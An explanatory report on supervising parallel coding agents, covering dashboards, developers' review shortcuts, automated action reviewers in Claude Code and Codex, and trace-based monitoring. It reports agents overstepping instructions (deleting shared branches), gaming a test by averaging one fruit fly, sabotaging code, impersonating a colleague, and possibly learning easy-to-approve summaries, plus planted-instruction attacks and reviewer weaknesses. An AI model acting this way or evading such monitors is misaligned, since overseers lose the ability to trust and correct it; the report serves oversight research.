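In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers from their company, nearly all of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on two small applications, one for dating and one for shopping, and had 20 minutes to work on six tickets (written requests for changes) in each. They used ParallelPilot for one application and only GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, for the other. The researchers varied which tool the developers used first and which application they used it on. In each application, two tickets required changes to the same file and another two depended on each other.

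| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who finished all 6, out of 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
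| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Tickets per minute rose by 63%, and developers ran about one more agent at once at their busiest. They also noticed far more easily when an agent needed their attention. The small increases in perceived control and successful interventions were not statistically significant, nor were the changes in confidence and trust. The experiment had 16 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

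The 63% gain came partly from developers who failed to finish all six tickets at least once. Those who finished all six both times took 12.4 minutes with ParallelPilot and 15.9 without it, which is about 28% more tickets per minute. The researchers confirmed that the code for each ticket existed, but they did not require anyone to review it and did not measure whether people could tell good code from bad. The 20-minute sessions also gave developers little time to forget what each agent was doing, which is one of the main difficulties of a full working day.

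The dashboard may not be the main reason for the improvement. People who reported the largest improvements in planning and isolating their tasks also tended to have the largest increases in tickets finished. Reported improvements in monitoring were correlated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with the number of tickets finished. These are correlations among 16 people, so they are only weak evidence. Of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first, six said they later applied what they had learned to the other application, for example by asking about file conflicts. If that helped them, the experiment understates the value of planning.

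Participants' comments help explain why they did not feel more in control. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting the agents' work. Two others said that, without the tool, checking each session in turn had helped them remember what the agents were doing. When the dashboard did the tracking, they lost some of that knowledge. Nine people saw no difference in which setup made the work easier to verify, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools.

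Another reason may be that agents are hard to redirect. One developer interviewed for an earlier study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), found that a corrected agent "doesn't get back on track", and so preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. If that is common, an early warning prevents some wasted work but gives the developer little control over the current run.

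### How coding products display parallel sessions

The experiment compared ParallelPilot with Copilot's command line and chat, but not with the overviews that companies now build into their products. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has one such overview. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* presents the overview as a replacement for multiple terminal tabs and an "overloaded mental ledger" of what to do next.

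Anthropic's guide *Agent view* describes a screen that groups sessions by state. Sessions that are ready for review or need input come first, followed by those still working and those that have ended. A small language model writes a one-line summary of each session. The user can open a panel that shows the agent's question and how long it has been waiting, and can often answer there without opening the transcript. The software also sends a notification when a session needs input, finishes or fails.

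Microsoft's *Manage agent sessions in VS Code* says that VS Code, the company's code editor, groups sessions by workspace by default. Microsoft's *Use the Agents window* describes a list with each session's status and the size of its changes, a grid for keeping several conversations in view, and a separate side bar for inspecting and validating the work. In July 2026, GitHub added a layout that places diffs (comparisons of the old and new code) beside the conversation (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *Manage Copilot coding agent tasks in Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes an earlier version of the session overview, which already included logs with Copilot's reasons for its changes.

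Each way of ordering sessions has a drawback. Grouping them by state, as Claude Code does, puts a blocked agent where the user will see it, but sessions move around the list when their state changes. ParallelPilot keeps each task in its agent's row, so the developer knows where to look but has to notice the blinking card. Grouping by workspace keeps related tasks together, which should make switching easier, but an urgent question may be far down the list. Long and colleagues did not compare orders, so their results do not show which works best.

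None of these arrangements puts the agents most likely to be wrong at the top. An agent that asks about an unclear requirement gets the developer's attention, but one that guesses wrongly stays in the "Working" group and then moves to "Completed" or "Ready for review", just like one that guessed correctly. Robotaxi monitoring has the same weakness when a car is confident but mistaken.

### Shortcuts in review

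Monitoring agents' status reduces the time they sit stalled, but careful review limits how many agents a developer can run much more than stalls do. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes, waits 8 minutes before its developer notices, and then needs 2 minutes of answers and 10 minutes of review. By the corrected fan-out formula, the developer can run two such agents. A dashboard that eliminates the wait raises the number to 2.7, and skipping the review as well raises it to 11.

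Developers rarely skip review altogether, but many shorten it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers seldom watched their agents work, perhaps because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. They did most of their checking afterwards, and the researchers identified four shortcuts they used.

Some developers judged an agent's work by its plan. One objected to anything in the plan that looked wrong, but said of the agent's later steps, "I don't care what it does in between." Checking only the plan saves a lot of reading, but developers who do this miss any departure from it.

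Others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests covered everything the customer wanted. That is true, but the difficult part of the review then becomes checking the tests. Several interviewees acknowledged that relying on tests works only as well as the tests are written.

Developers also commonly skimmed summaries, function names or a diagram of how the data moved, and investigated anything odd. Skimming can catch a missing component, but it will probably miss a wrong calculation inside a sensibly named function.

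Developers trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One released a feature in the programming language Go after knowing the language for only about a month, and admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave two agents the same prompt and had more confidence when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but two agents can make the same mistake, especially if both misread a vague instruction.

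The interviewees let agents run freely on prototypes, but one developer read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on an explanation of how it worked. After each correction, a developer has to review the code again, because the agent may also have changed something else.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations. They are probably right about low-stakes work, but interviews cannot measure how many mistakes get through.

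### Checks that miss the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured this with 36 people, who each completed six short programming tasks with an agent's help. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and code with a silent defect, one that passed the checks, in the other two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read the code, run their own tests or question the agent.

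In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the total should be zero but the code would return the full charge. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

The table follows the 71 silent-defect tasks for which the researchers had results.

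| Stage | Tasks that got this far |
|---|---|
| The agent's code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did more than the required check | 65 |
| The extra checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Defects most often remained because participants relied on general checks, such as running the same example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five other cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not recognise it. Participants' confidence was little help in identifying the failures, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

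The overall rate depends heavily on the tasks. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest one. The programs were short, and the researchers chose the defects. A developer reviewing real work has more code to read but often knows the project better. Each participant also supervised only one agent at a time.

After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks could expose the defect, and they recognised it more often when a check exposed it, but they did not check more often. Some of the improvement may come from ordinary practice rather than the feedback, or from suspicion that the study contained traps, which one participant mentioned.

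Visible failures may also make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, developers whose agents usually succeed will be less careful for most of the day.

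Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A company that rewards developers for quick approvals may therefore be rewarding the ones who miss defects. The difference does not prove that slowing down helps, because finding a defect creates extra work.

A direct warning is not always enough either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye, Zou and colleagues with more than 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Some of them said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

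### When the answer is right and the method is wrong

Tests and spot checks mostly cover results, which can be correct by luck. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, gives an example from a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents perform routine analyses. (Passi also worked on the interviews about shortcuts.) In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group.

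The agent used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed the test. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. The same method could easily have given a wrong answer with another set of flies, and an average based on one animal also doesn't show how much the animals differ.

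In another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher began with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its front legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they do not, an early step in the analysis has gone wrong, and a biologist can see this in seconds without reading the transcript.

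Some errors don't show up in the plot. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the plot still looks plausible, but each label is on the wrong frame. Somebody would have to compare a few labels with the video to find the error.

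The laboratory team examined runs after they had finished, so the example does not show that people can make such checks on several live agents. The plot works because someone who understands flies chose it for this analysis, which suggests that useful checks are specific to the task. A general dashboard has no equivalent, so a developer would have to supply a check for each kind of task.

### Choosing what a dashboard shows

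A full log contains much of the evidence a reviewer needs, but it is hard to read. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to find out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. At a workshop of the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction, Kitano, Carlson and colleagues described a six-week deployment of three research agents. Long and colleagues report that its users could not manage the "overwhelming information" and that the team sorted the agents' records into categories. Categories make a record easier to find, but the user still has to judge what it means.

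The table separates what common features reveal about an agent's status from what they reveal about its work.

| Feature | Status | Quality of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions grouped by state | Which agents need a reply | Nothing |
| Waiting time | How long an agent has been blocked | Nothing |
| One-line summary | What the agent is doing, by its own account | Very little |
| Size of the changes and files touched | Roughly how much the agent has done | Whether it has strayed outside its task |
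| Diff beside the conversation | Little | What changed, for someone who can read the code |
| List of requirements that no test covers | Nothing | Where passing tests are no evidence |
| Links from a result to the steps behind it | Little | Whether the method was acceptable |

Claude Code, VS Code and ParallelPilot between them already have the features in the first five rows. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting untested requirements, which would address the most common failure in their experiment. In the billing task, participants would have known to try a refund if they had seen a note that no test included one. Someone has to list the untested requirements, however, and an agent may leave out one that it misunderstood.

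Passi and Singh propose letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. In the fruit fly task, clicking on the average could have revealed that it came from one animal. The steps shown would need to come from the agent's recorded actions, because an explanation the agent writes afterwards may be wrong. Neither team has tested whether its proposal helps people find mistakes.

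More detail also brings back some of the reading that the dashboard was meant to save. Long and colleagues therefore suggest setting the level of detail for each task rather than for the whole tool. A typo fix might need only a green card. For a database schema change, the dashboard could open the diff and show the untested requirements before letting the developer mark the task as done.

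## Claude Code: from human approval to an automated reviewer

Anthropic designed Claude Code to ask its user before running a command or changing a file, because undoing a command that has deleted a database or published a password is much harder than discarding faulty code. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans to "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions.

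### Approving almost everything

The original design is now called manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code asks for permission to use some types of tools but not others, and users can tell it not to ask again.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, the equivalent of alert fatigue for people who repeatedly click "approve".

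The 97% does not prove this by itself. Most proposed commands are harmless, so a user who read every one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. The 39% is ambiguous too, since people may reject a plan only because they want a different feature.

Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. With these rules, 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a program such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

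Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

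Anthropic interprets the data as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that even experienced users don't interrupt the agent in more than 90% of turns. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges, so their higher interruption rate is only weak evidence that they watch more closely.

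### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses an example adapted from the company's incident log to explain what the reviewer should stop. A user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a project), and the agent proposes a command that would delete several of them from a shared server.

Claude Code first checks whether an action needs review. Reading and searching files doesn't, and neither does editing files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Users' rules can exempt other actions, but auto mode suspends rules as broad as "allow anything run through Python". Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of further agents.

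The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, since a file or web page may contain planted instructions. The reviewer did worse on a test of agents that had overstepped their instructions when Anthropic left this material in. But without this material, the reviewer cannot always tell where the agent got a name or a number. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts about the project, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

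The reviewer then decides in two stages. First it makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block, it considers the same material again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the false-positive rate was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for the two stages together.

The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing checks on shared systems. The reviewer also considers whether the user authorised the action. It blocks the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A clear request can authorise many risky actions, but to send code or secrets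 to an outside destination, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the decision. For example, it could list the branches and ask which ones to delete. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a user, it stops instead.

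This makes false alarms much less disruptive. If each of the 20,000 daily runs in the opening example contained 100 harmless actions that needed review, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce 8,000 wrong blocks a day. That would be far too many for people to review, but here most of them only require the agent to make one more attempt.

The limits on blocks work less well for a fleet. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding systems, each of Claude Code's background agents keeps its own count of blocked actions. This prevents one agent's trouble from affecting the others. But if a mistake in shared instructions leads 500 agents to attempt the same forbidden action twice each, the reviewer blocks 1,000 actions and no agent reaches its limit. An operator would need a fleet-wide count to notice the problem.

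The second stage also raises the reviewer's miss rate. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it was 6.6% after the first stage and 17% after both. With so few cases, the true rate after both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

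### Codex and the sandbox

OpenAI released a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond those limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

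Even after the reduction from 720 questions to three, a large fleet would still need hours of human attention. At those rates, 20,000 runs a day of 100 actions each would produce 144,000 requests under manual approval, which would take 200 hours to answer at five seconds each. With the automated reviewer, people would get 600 questions a day, which would take 20 hours if each took two minutes to understand and answer.

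The table compares the two designs, using the description of Codex in OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Reading, edits inside the project, and actions the user's narrower rules allow | Anything the sandbox already permits |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, the agent's actions and some facts about the project | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and its relevant actions and their results |
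| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| What happens at the limit | Manual approval, or the run ends if there is nobody to ask | The turn ends with a warning |

OpenAI's reviewer has more context and can look up missing information, but it also reads more text that an attacker could have planted. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of cases where an agent overstepped and 99.3% of cases in three categories of planted-instruction attack. The companies used different tests, so these figures do not show which design is better.

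Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, and that testers misled it into approving some commands. It also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

### One dangerous command in each session

Approval rates do not show whether people notice danger. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, an even higher share than Claude Code's users approve. To measure how well people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved commands as usual. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did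 no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also published how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to complete the table of their decisions.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
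| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking these testers to check everything auto mode allowed would have stopped only six more dangerous commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses were unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. They caught fewer, presumably because some dangerous commands are hard for both people and models to recognise.

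Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

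Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the result to support a change that makes the product more convenient. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have done them little harm. A developer may be quicker to recognise a command that would delete a database they built. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

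These differences make 13.6% a poor estimate for developers in general, but developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode. Some people who read every command carefully may catch that many. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for these people, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

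Anthropic also did not publish how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions. This false-positive rate matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. The 0.4% rate comes from an earlier version and different work, although it suggests that the reviewer was not blocking most commands.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that takes its title from Anthropic's, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant approval prompts. But Willison points out that auto mode allowed 11% of dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions.

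### Flagged sessions and synthetic attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, drawing on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

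These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer. The manual sessions would then contain about six cases of serious harm and the auto-mode sessions about seven. Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged each kind. Users also choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

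Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested how well auto mode handles deliberate attacks by inserting synthetic ones into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the reviewer had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% figure does not estimate the reviewer's miss rate in ordinary work.

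Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the result is better evidence that the models resist these attacks than that the reviewer stops them.

### Blind spots that every agent shares

Auto mode did much worse when outside researchers gave agents deliberately vague tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version on requests with a clear aim but no clear limits on what the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that overstepped. More than a third of all actions in the test never reached the reviewer because they were edits to project files, which agents often used to get the same effect as a command. Among the actions it did review, the reviewer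 missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

A reviewer can also be wrong because the command does not show what will happen. A command to clear out old files before rebuilding a program may also delete the source code, depending on instructions stored in the project. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asked for a tool that secretly did damage, each paired with a version in which the tool was harmless. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval. The reviewer in this test was not an Anthropic model, so the result is better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product.

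Wu and colleagues then replaced the reviewer with one that judges commands by their observed effects. Their system runs each command in an isolated environment and gives the reviewer a short report of what the command changed or tried to contact. If the reviewer blocks the command, the system restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and the system blocked only 2% of the harmless twins. The method cannot undo effects outside the isolated environment, such as a message already sent, and a tool might behave differently the next time it runs.

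A person who saw only the command would have the same blind spot. But people differ in what they know and notice, while one reviewer model may make the same mistake for every agent it checks. If 50 developers each had an independent 13.6% chance of refusing a dangerous command, the chance that all 50 would approve it would be less than one in a thousand, and the first refusal could warn the others. A single reviewer model that misjudges the command may allow it all 50 times, leaving no refusal to alert anyone.

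This advantage of human approval depends on having many people. One operator responsible for 50 agents also has consistent blind spots, and gets tired. A team could regain some variety by having a different model check a sample of what the first reviewer allowed, though the two models may share weaknesses.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Automated review could also make people worse at the decisions still left to them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that today's agents already do this, even when a person formally approves each step. Their premise is that someone must judge an agent's actions while it runs, because developers cannot test every possible sequence beforehand.

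But that person is usually also the user, who has a task to finish. To judge a request properly, the user has to remember the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee the effects of the action. A ready-made proposal also makes it easy to agree. Companies tell users to check the agent's work but give them little help.

Another part of the argument is that people gradually lose the skills they need for checking. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, which leaves them less prepared for the rare moment when they must take over. Beginners may never acquire the skills. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on AI use that found weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and excessive reliance on the system.

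They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's careless approval counts as success. The next version may then learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would weaken scrutiny further. An agent might also learn which failures people often overlook.

The proposed remedies include asking users to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, requiring explicit checks before consequential actions, and grouping related steps for review together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

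They also answer several objections. They respond to the claim that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines, by arguing that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent through many steps. Better explanations would help, but a tired person may not read them, and explanations can create misplaced trust. Developers also can't rely on better-aligned models to remove the need for oversight, because training on users' preferences may reward outputs that make people less sceptical.

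The argument about attention fits the 1,053-tester experiment well. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is less direct. Much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on people who oversee agents. They present the feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed one.

The main alternative is to stop asking people about routine actions and save their attention for plans and exceptions. Anthropic had already argued in February that people do not need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters, and that laws requiring such approval would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Users reject 39% of plans, so they at least engage with them. Removing routine prompts probably wouldn't weaken users' skills much either, since clicking "approve" 97 times out of 100 is poor practice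 for judging a dangerous command.

The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve human attention for decisions that need it. But if a user checks only the plan, as some of the interviewed developers did, and the reviewer allows a departure from it, the user may never find out.

Exceptions have a similar weakness, because the reviewer decides what counts as one. A user who saw only the reviewer's exceptions would have seen none of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed in Anthropic's experiment. A team that relies on exceptions needs another way to find the reviewer's mistakes, such as planting test commands or checking a sample of approved actions.

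## What traces, spending and network traffic reveal about agents

A team needs a record of what its agents did before it can check a sample of the actions an automated reviewer approved. Many companies collect this record with tracing software, which engineers already used to find slow or broken steps in ordinary programs. A trace lists each step of a run with its timing, cost and errors. It contains much less than a transcript, but software can compare thousands of traces in seconds.

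### One run as a tree of timed steps

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for traces, including *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* for AI agents. Each timed step in a trace is called a span, and a span can contain others. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a coding assistant's trace has one `invoke_agent` span for the whole run. That span contains a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each use of a tool.

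The table shows an invented trace of an agent that is trying to fix a bug.

| Span | Seconds from start | Input tokens | Output tokens | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` bug-fixer | 0–41 | | | Normally |
| – `chat` | 0–4 | 3,000 | 200 | With a tool call |
| – `execute_tool` read_file | 4–5 | | | Normally |
| – `chat` | 5–10 | 5,200 | 300 | With a tool call |
| – `execute_tool` run_tests | 10–35 | | | Error: timeout |
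| – `chat` | 35–41 | 5,600 | 250 | Normally |

The tests took 25 of the run's 41 seconds and timed out, yet the agent wrote a final answer and the run ended normally. An operator could search for every run with this pattern. But the trace does not show whether the agent told the user that the tests had timed out or claimed that the bug was fixed.

Traces that follow OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts, answers and the details of tool calls by default. According to its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, this content is often large and sensitive. A team can choose to record it in the trace, or store it separately with stricter access and put only a reference in the trace. With the default settings, a shell command that lists files and one that deletes a database both appear as a successful call to the same tool.

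"Error" is also a narrow term here, covering timeouts, crashes and rejected requests but not bad decisions. Technical errors can still explain failures that look like poor judgement. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the records of 58 failed runs by a team of agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent. The surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so people who read only the answers would have blamed the agents.

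The model receives the whole conversation again at each call, so the token count in the example includes much of the same text three times. Providers usually cache the repeated text and charge less for it. The conventions count cached tokens as input, which gives a total of 13,800 tokens for this run, but software that leaves them out could report as few as 5,600. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, therefore advises developers to convert the counts to a common basis before putting them on a cost dashboard.

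Different products still record different things. According to the documentation of Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing traces, Claude Code sets many of the standard fields but not token usage, agent names or the standard span names. Honeycomb's customers have to fill these in. The conventions were still under development in August 2026 and had no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). But support is growing. In October 2026 Anthropic began testing a feature that sends traces from its developer platform to customers' own monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

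### Grouping thousands of runs

Searching traces works when an operator knows what to look for. To find problems nobody has thought of, a team can have a model summarise every run and then group the summaries.

Anthropic described an early system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. It was built for conversations with the Claude chatbot, not for agents. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. A model names each group and sorts the groups into broader categories. An analyst can start from a category such as "writing computer code" and work down to the smaller groups within it.

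With Clio, Anthropic found a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines. The company prohibits this, but no single conversation broke the rules, so a monitor that judged one conversation at a time would have missed the network.

Docent, which the non-profit laboratory Transluce released in 2025, applies similar methods to agent transcripts. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, such as "the agent changes a test to make it pass", and a model searches the transcripts for it and groups the matches. LangChain and other companies that sell tracing software have since added automatic grouping to their products.

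Grouping is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If software sorts the 20,000 daily runs in the opening example into 400 groups, each contains 50 runs on average. The four harmful runs could easily end up in a group with 46 harmless runs on similar tasks, and the group's name would describe the majority. Even if the four formed their own group, Clio might not display it, because it hides very small groups to protect privacy.

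A summary can also be accurate but leave out the one action that mattered. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The summary "Asked a colleague for the location and waited" would be accurate, but it would omit the renaming. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

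A model can do better when it reads the whole transcript to answer specific questions. Wang and colleagues had a separate copy of Claude read each failed run and complete a form with 38 fields, including where the first error occurred and whether anything contradicted it. In 72% of 95 failed runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, none of the agents acted on that evidence. The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, which would have left plenty of time to intervene.

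These results are encouraging for monitors that read runs in progress, but the 72% figure does not estimate such a monitor's recall. Claude had the information that each run had failed, which makes warning signs easier to recognise. The study also included no successful runs, so it could not measure the method's false-alarm rate.

### Finding unusual spending

Having a model read every transcript costs money, but checking how many tokens each run used costs almost nothing. The total can reveal an agent that is stuck in a loop or doing work nobody asked for.

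A fixed limit for all runs works badly, because a large code migration may need a hundred times as many tokens as a short summary. A better method compares each run with others of the same type:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{value} - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{median absolute deviation}}$$

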